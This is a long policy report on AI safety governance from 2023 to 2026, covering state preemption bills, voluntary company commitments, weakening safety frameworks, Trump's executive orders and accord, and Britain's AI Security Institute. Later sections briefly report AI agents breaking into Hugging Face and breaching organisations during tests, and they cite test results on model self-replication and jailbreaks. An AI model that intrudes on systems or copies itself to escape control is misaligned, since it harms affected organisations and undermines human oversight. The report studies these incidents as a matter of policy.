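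Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, released as a draft in June, would have imposed federal duties on AI developers in exchange for preempting some state laws. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo an audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

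Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation and make American AI less competitive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, says inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

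Opponents answer that states acted because Congress did not, and that a freeze could outlast the problem it was meant to solve. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said at a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes and fraud with the states. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had warned that technology companies would use a three-year freeze to attack other state laws in court.

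The patchwork argument is fairly strong for AI law as a whole, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by CCIA's count. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, because California and New York share a threshold, a revenue test and most of their duties. The conflicts Schruers described at the December debate came from online safety laws, so preempting the frontier laws would do little to fix them. Some of those online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it.

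### Where preemption stood in December 2026

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It covers models above 10^26 operations and would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office described the bill as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

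Then the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the bill to "floor preemption", under which the federal rule is a minimum and stricter state laws survive. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, whereas a federal rule that was also a ceiling would override it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

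By early December no preemption bill had become law, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January. A broad freeze on state laws looks unlikely before 2029, when the next Congress ends. Trump could veto a federal floor, and Democrats, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities that override a veto. The state laws are therefore probably safe from Congress for now, though the Justice Department can still challenge them in court.

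### Did the goal survive, or only the number?

| Part | End of 2023 | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, using the Defense Production Act | No federal reporting duty; statutes in three states | Lost federally, stronger in the states |
| Name | Executive order 14110 | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Gone |
| Mandate | Collect reports on the largest training runs | Make developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Partly survived |
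| Working function | First survey in preparation | No federal reports; California's developers owe incident reports and risk summaries to the state | Mostly lost |

The 10^26 threshold has lasted better than the rest of the federal reporting requirement. Biden's officials meant it as a stopgap, but it now determines which developers must comply with state law, and it appeared in a Republican's bill in Utah and a bipartisan bill in the House. It lasted partly because legislators who wanted to regulate only the largest developers could use an existing figure. The European Union uses a lower threshold of 10^25.

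The state laws may be an improvement if the threshold's supporters wanted outsiders to know more about how companies handle severe risks, but if they wanted the federal government to know about the largest projects while they were under way, the goal has failed so far. The FRONTIER Act would not obviously revive it, because the act mainly requires published information, risk plans, incident reports and audits. More recent federal policy relies on cooperation. Executive order 14409 directs agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

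## Did companies keep their voluntary commitments after the government that sought them left?

AI companies made their 2023 promises to the White House voluntarily, so no president could repeal them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the promises stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order. But on public evidence up to the end of 2024, the 16 signatories had met only about half of what they promised, so compliance was already patchy before the government changed.

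### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed in July 2023 and eight more in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises but doesn't define what would count as breaking them. The middle column below suggests a test for each, close to the original wording. The last column gives the average score from Wang and colleagues, whose method is explained further down.

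| Promise to the White House | What would clearly break it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help | Releasing a major new model that no outside expert has tested | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | Joining no forum for sharing it | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Giving access to staff who don't need it, or having no programme against insider threats | 17% or 23% |
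| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Offering no bounty or prize that covers AI systems | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Releasing a new image generator with no watermark or record of origin | 92% |
| Publish reports on significant new models | Releasing one without safety results or known limitations | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | Hard to say, since almost any research would count | 55% |
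| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Hard to say, for the same reason | 35% |

In the July text, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without breaking them. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best. Companies intended the promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, whoever was president. The text doesn't specify whether state law counts, so a company might now argue that California's SB 53 has released it from some of its promises.

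In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley, 16 companies made a further set of promises, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies repeated most of the 2023 list and also agreed to:

- publish a safety framework, meaning a policy for managing severe risks, by the next summit, which France held in February 2025
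- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds
- give public reasons if their approach changed.

Anyone can see whether a company missed the deadline for its framework. It is much harder to tell whether a company has deployed a model above its own threshold, because most thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. The permission to change approach also weakens the other commitments, since a company could raise a threshold shortly before its next model reached it, publish its reasons and claim to have kept its word.

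### Compliance before January 2025

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

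The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. If so, some of what looks like compliance would have happened without the promises, but the study has no baseline from before July 2023 to test this.

The scores for individual promises also have limitations. Watermarking did best partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. There are two figures for model weights because the study gives Palantir nothing for this promise in its text and full marks in its tables. Either way, this promise has the lowest score of the eight, though a company with excellent security might reasonably decline to describe it in public. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company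 kept a promise, which is weaker than proof that the company broke it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their testing agreements with the US institute. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before deployment, but by late April 2024 three had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The governments that had sought these promises were still in office.

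### What the evidence shows about the period since

Wang and colleagues' evidence stops 20 days before Trump's inauguration, so it can't show any effect of his administration. The deadline for publishing frameworks under the Seoul commitments fell after the inauguration, so there is no earlier record of whether companies met it. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, and the change of US president is unlikely to explain why those three hadn't published.

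The commitments did not suddenly collapse. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained signatories on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks into Trump's term, though the new signatories may have agreed to sign earlier. Companies have probably improved on one of the 30 questions, which concerns sharing information with government. Google and Microsoft signed testing agreements with the American center in 2026, so by Wang and colleagues' standard, the number of signatories sharing information would rise from two to four.

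To isolate an effect of the new administration, researchers would need to ask the same 30 questions again using evidence from 2025 and 2026. They would also need a comparison group of companies that faced the same competition under a different government. Only two of the 16 signatories, Cohere and Stability AI, have their headquarters outside the United States, which is too few for such a group.

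### How company frameworks changed

Weakening is easier to see in the safety frameworks, because companies publish successive versions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores cover what companies promise in writing, and their conduct could be better or worse.

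A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, triple the median. That companies could reach this score by copying one another suggests that many of the gaps come from choice rather than technical difficulty.

xAI's framework became weaker between February and August 2025. The earlier version committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the later one did not. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI "may notify" it. xAI published no explanation that would let outsiders tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Both versions date from after the inauguration, so the comparison cannot show what changed in January 2025.

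The most important change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The policy had been a model for the idea that a company should stop if it could not make its next system safe. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in all three of the early company policies it examined. Stelling and colleagues' 34% seems to reflect the older version of Anthropic's policy, since they credited the company with a promise to pause training.

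Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on which part of the text matters more. The text requires a company that changes its approach to explain why, and Anthropic did so at length. But the companies' strongest commitment in Seoul was not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold, and that promise means little if it applies only when rivals stop too.

### Politics, competition or experience?

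A company risks less by weakening a promise when the government that asked for it has gone. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it left office in January 2025. If politics were the main cause, one would expect companies to weaken their promises at about the same time, early in 2025, but Anthropic kept its pledge for another 13 months.

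Competition is a better explanation for Anthropic's decision, because the company gave up the kind of pause that rivals could exploit. Other frameworks reflect the same concern. Meta's promise to stop, for example, applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could release Meta from it. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk against one another. Politics still matters, because pausing alone looks like a bigger disadvantage when the government's aim is American dominance.

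Companies may also have learned that their early commitments were badly designed. They made these commitments before anyone had much experience testing for dangerous abilities, and some thresholds may have been too strict or too vague to use. This is a legitimate reason to rewrite a policy, but outsiders can assess whether it applies only when a company publishes its reasoning.

State law may also have given companies an incentive to weaken their frameworks. SB 53, which took effect less than two months before Anthropic's change, lets California fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and a vaguer framework is harder to violate. The timing does not prove that the law influenced Anthropic, and xAI weakened its framework before the law existed, but future studies should check for this effect.

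Competition is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic, although the evidence is circumstantial. For xAI there is too little to choose between them.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page accord, each company is to set up four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

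| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Internal controls | Test models before major releases and protect their weights | Monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking |
| Internal oversight | No specific body | A team to check the controls and an independent board committee |
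| Outside auditor | Outside experts help with testing, but no auditor | An external auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | Not among the four layers |
| Enforcement | None | None |

Amazon and Microsoft signed the July 2023 commitments but are missing from the accord. xAI is the only one of the six that never signed those commitments, though it did sign in Seoul.

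The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises about who should check a company's work. Those promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold companies to account, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The new arrangements also address gaps in companies' internal audits, on which Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they assessed, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, a score of zero.

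But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors will report to a committee of the company's board. None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, nor do the four layers require it. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments let the public verify what companies do, and the accord is a step back from 2023 on this point.

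The accord has the same legal force as the earlier commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", and it adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees a legal risk in the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards, and notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

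The accord now has deadlines, which the 2023 promises lacked. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders could check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company or the White House announces it.

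### Why the same instrument came back

Even before the accord, Trump's government had returned to its predecessor's methods. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. The Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration was rebuilding what it had dismantled, according to Fortune (2026).

Two governments with opposing views both ended up wanting outside checks on advanced models, which is some evidence that the goal was robust. Nobody forced Trump to ask for external auditors, and the risks that worried him overlapped with those on Biden's list.

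The choice of voluntary promises is weaker evidence. They need no vote in Congress and let a president respond quickly to public alarm. They also require so little of companies that a successor gains almost nothing by attacking them. The White House (2024) described Biden's executive order as building on the companies' promises, yet only the order was revoked. The 2023 text called the promises a first step towards binding obligations, whereas the accord says only that it "may make sense" to write its measures into law as the technology develops.

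The government's response to a missed deadline will help show which of these readings is right. If a company has no auditor in January 2027 and officials press it to appoint one, they probably want the audits themselves. If they do nothing, they probably valued the announcement more than the audits.

| Part | End of 2023 | December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None; public promises | Still none, but California can penalise companies that break their own frameworks | Survived, and slightly stronger |
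| Name | Voluntary AI commitments | White House Accord on Super Intelligence for the newer promises | Replaced in federal policy |
| Mandate | Test models, share information on risks, protect models from theft | Controls, audits and board oversight; nobody has revoked the older promises | Partly survived |
| Working function | Companies beginning to test and disclose | About half met by the end of 2024; some frameworks weaker since; accord deadlines still ahead | Partly working, with no reliable trend |

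In 2023, a screen that tested only whether a change of government would end these commitments would have correctly passed them, but it would have missed the risk that the companies themselves would weaken them.

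## Can AI policy reverse without an election?

The Trump administration began in January 2025 by removing rules on AI developers. In 2026, under the same president, it invited companies to show officials their unreleased models and persuaded six of them to accept outside audits. Its stated aim was still American dominance, and it still refused to impose general duties on developers. The reversal was partial because the administration wanted more checks on advanced AI than before but kept them voluntary.

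### The position in 2025

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after taking office, made AI dominance the goal. Vice President JD Vance took the same position at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. In December, Trump moved against state AI laws with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which still invoked Executive Order 14179.

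The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more mixed. Most of it concerned faster innovation, new data centres and exports of American technology, but it also asked agencies to:

- test the most advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons
- support research into how models reach their outputs and how people can control them
- prepare the government to respond to AI incidents
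- make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

The plan did not require AI developers to submit their models, but it gave the Commerce Department's testing center much of the work of assessing what advanced models can do. This makes the changes of 2026 look less sudden. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Taft, describes the June 2026 order as the first to give the government a role in proactively assessing these capabilities. That may be true if only executive orders are counted.

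### Mythos and the plans of spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company released the model only to selected organisations because it was so capable at cyberattack and defence. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

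The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles still met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Global News reported that the White House then promised similar discussions with other AI companies. By early May the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

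On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering oversight of new AI models before their release. *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (Citizen Digital, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, called this a "sharp reversal". The options included a formal government review, though some officials wanted only early access, with no power to block a release. These reports relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further in public. He suggested releasing models that create vulnerabilities only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (Bloomberg, 2026). Companies need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new drug, so his comparison implied that AI models would need a licence.

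### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that it called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Unnamed officials blamed a last-minute call from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, also raised the possibility that the ceremony was called off because the companies' top executives could not attend.

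Accounts of the cancelled draft differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review with reporting requirements for developers, but the full draft that Gizmodo published contains neither. Several sources had also told CyberScoop (2026) that it was voluntary. Trump called the order a "blocker", which Tech Policy Press found hard to reconcile with the draft.

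| | Plans reported in early May | Draft of 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of new models | Options included a formal government review | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Early government access | Some officials favoured it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Compulsory licensing | Hassett's comparison with drugs implied it | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Duty to report training runs | None reported | None | None |
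| Commerce Department's role | Its testing center might do the reviews | Agencies consult the head of NIST | Agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the head of NIST |

The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework with three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold, using classified tests of cyber abilities.
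2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the signed text, the 30-day window ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, often describe the window as 30 days before public release. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

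Section 3(c) prevents agencies from citing these provisions as authority for a compulsory licence. Congress could still pass a law requiring one, and a president could issue a new order.

Unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order, the new test depends on what a model can do. That is a better guide to danger, but outsiders can't see what threshold the NSA has set. The definition also covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

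Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would also reduce the government's workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six were covered and each used the full window, the average number under review at once would be the rate of arrival times the length of the window:

- 90-day window: (6 ÷ 90) × 90 = 6 models
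- 30-day window: (6 ÷ 90) × 30 = 2 models.

A small testing staff could cope more easily with two models, but officials and companies would have less time to fix whatever they found.

Otherwise the signed order closely resembles the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found one other notable change, to the Commerce Secretary's place in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, called the order "practically the same document". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also found the two versions nearly identical. Trump rejected and then accepted almost the same policy within 12 days.

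Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials could use an open-ended order to control much more than security. Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the draft, though they accepted that companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not, and that officials could favour some businesses when choosing trusted partners. They thought the likely alternative was worse, because the government would still seek access to models through private channels, but without stable rules.

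### From the July break-ins to the Super Intelligence Force

On 20 July, seven weeks after the order, OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. Concern about AI grew after these incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). In September Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of new models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

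Trump responded by rejecting calls for guardrails and blaming "negative forces" for the concerns. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Yet on 29 September he signed the voluntary accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the same day Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

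On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Vance and Bessent are also members. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles.

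The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Counting from the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force is also expected to examine how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Clayton emphasized competition, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

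The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. On 3 December, officials met the six companies to set deadlines for the accord. According to CNA, officials at the meeting also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

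By then the administration still had not generally required developers to obtain licenses or report to the government. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued in May that it would accept nothing stronger than voluntary cooperation. This was true of its general rules but not of its treatment of individual companies, since the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models. A government can therefore reject licensing in principle and still block a particular model.

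### Why did the policy move?

New capabilities and incidents, rivalry between officials, and public opinion could each have moved the policy. None of them accounts for every step.

| Step | Capabilities and incidents | Rivalry between officials | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to review models, April and early May | Well | Badly | Partly |
| Cancellation on 21 May | Badly | Well | Badly |
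| Signing on 2 June | Partly | Well | Partly |
| Rejection of guardrails in September | Badly | Badly | Badly |
| Accord and Force, September and October | Well | Partly | Partly |

The case for new capabilities as an explanation is that senior officials reacted to Mythos within days, and the order that followed dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity. But Mythos may have sped up work that had already begun. One unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that before Mythos appeared, officials had been preparing a framework for testing the AI that governments use. New capabilities also don't explain the cancellation, since AI had not become less dangerous by 21 May. And if incidents drove policy directly, the July break-ins should have made Trump more receptive to guardrails in September.

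Rivalry fits the stop and restart much better. Bessent thought that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly, and their disagreement became a "turf clash", according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Officials told WIRED that the two men then joined Wiles in reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by warning that the White House could not put off a framework forever. But Mythos, not rivalry, explains why officials started competing over AI security in April.

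The evidence about rivalry also comes mostly from unnamed people who may want to claim credit or shift blame. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with securing the shorter window and a voluntary framework. The leaked draft was already voluntary before he helped stop it, so either he won that point earlier or the source gave him too much credit.

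Public opinion gave Trump a reason to act on AI, but it also makes some of his choices harder to understand. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to require testing of advanced models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that much of Trump's base favoured regulation when technology executives persuaded him to postpone the order. If Trump was following his supporters, it is hard to explain the cancellation or an order without the compulsory tests they had asked for.

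Public opinion seems to have influenced how the administration presented its policy more than the policy itself. The Force is to consult consumers and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the new term was also a matter of presentation, and voters showed in the midterms that they viewed AI poorly. In the month after those elections, the administration renewed its campaign for the term but announced no binding rules on AI developers.

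Bargaining with Congress may also have played a part. In May an industry source told The Daily Signal that talk of vetting models had made Democrats more willing to negotiate on the national AI framework Trump wanted (*Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). That could explain why the White House let ambitious plans circulate, but not why it then cancelled a modest one.

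Most likely, Mythos put model testing on the agenda and a struggle among officials and companies determined how far the order went. Trump's September remarks need a simpler explanation. Frazier and Rozenshtein relay an unnamed source's view that he "just hates regulation", and his public statements since January 2025 are consistent with that.

### What a fixed position would have missed

Suppose an analyst in January 2025 had written a scenario in which the administration opposed all checks on advanced AI until January 2029. By December 2026, the scenario would have been right about licensing and compulsory compute reports but wrong about early access to models and outside auditors, both of which the administration asked for. An analyst who rewrote the scenario after Hassett's remark on 6 May 2026 might have made the opposite mistake and assumed compulsory approval for the rest of the term.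 The draft order disclaimed compulsory approval about two weeks later.

Gradual change would also have been a poor assumption. The administration kept its general approach for more than 14 months, then changed it with an order signed eight weeks after Mythos was announced. A scenario that updated the government's position only at elections would have missed both the change and its trigger.

Trump may be unusually changeable, so one administration can't show how often AI policy reverses without an election elsewhere. His administration changed its methods as new models appeared and as different people got the president's attention, but it never gave up its aim of dominance or accepted a general licensing system. A more accurate scenario would keep the aim fixed and let the methods vary within the term.

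That difference affects some of the 2023 goals more than others. Government testing of new models could serve American dominance, so the administration kept returning to voluntary versions of it. Mandatory reporting of large training runs was harder to reconcile with the administration's dislike of regulation, and neither the May draft nor the signed order restored it.

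## How did political change outside the United States affect AI safety policy?

Between June 2024 and July 2026, Britain had two new prime ministers, Canada and South Korea each had a new leader, and voters elected a new European Parliament. Several of these governments also delayed or dropped AI rules that had looked likely in 2023. There are at least three possible causes, of which Trump is the most obvious, and each would have led to these changes at a different time.

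If a local change of government caused the policy shift, the shift should come soon after the new government takes office. Pressure from Washington could hardly have mattered before Trump won the election of 5 November 2024, though governments may have begun to adjust before his inauguration. If the cause was a wider turn towards economic growth and national security, the shift should have started earlier and should appear in countries with quite different relations with the United States.

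### Britain's institute under a new name

Labour inherited the UK's AI institute from Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes its focus as risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

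Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". He kept loss of control, the risk that many supporters of the original institute worried about most, among its concerns. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described scientists who wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) warned Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The tasks that Lutnick set for the American center include nothing as explicit about such risks.

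The institute's later work fits this account. In December 2025 it published a report on two years of testing. AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the technology department (DSIT) release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had also risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

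The same report covered self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. Success rates in tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. An institute concerned only with crime would have had little reason to run these tests.

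Its funding grew too. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported a £240 million allocation, and the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the same figure. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The larger sums ministers sometimes quote, such as the £500 million in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, also cover cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

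### The dispute over access to American models

Funding could not guarantee the institute access to models for testing, because its agreements with developers are voluntary and most leading developers are American. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official defended the request as existing policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relayed a report by Politico.

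The institute lost access to an important model when Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, but it did not lose access to every model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The timing was awkward for Britain because its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week, arguing that the institute should take a leading role in international AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

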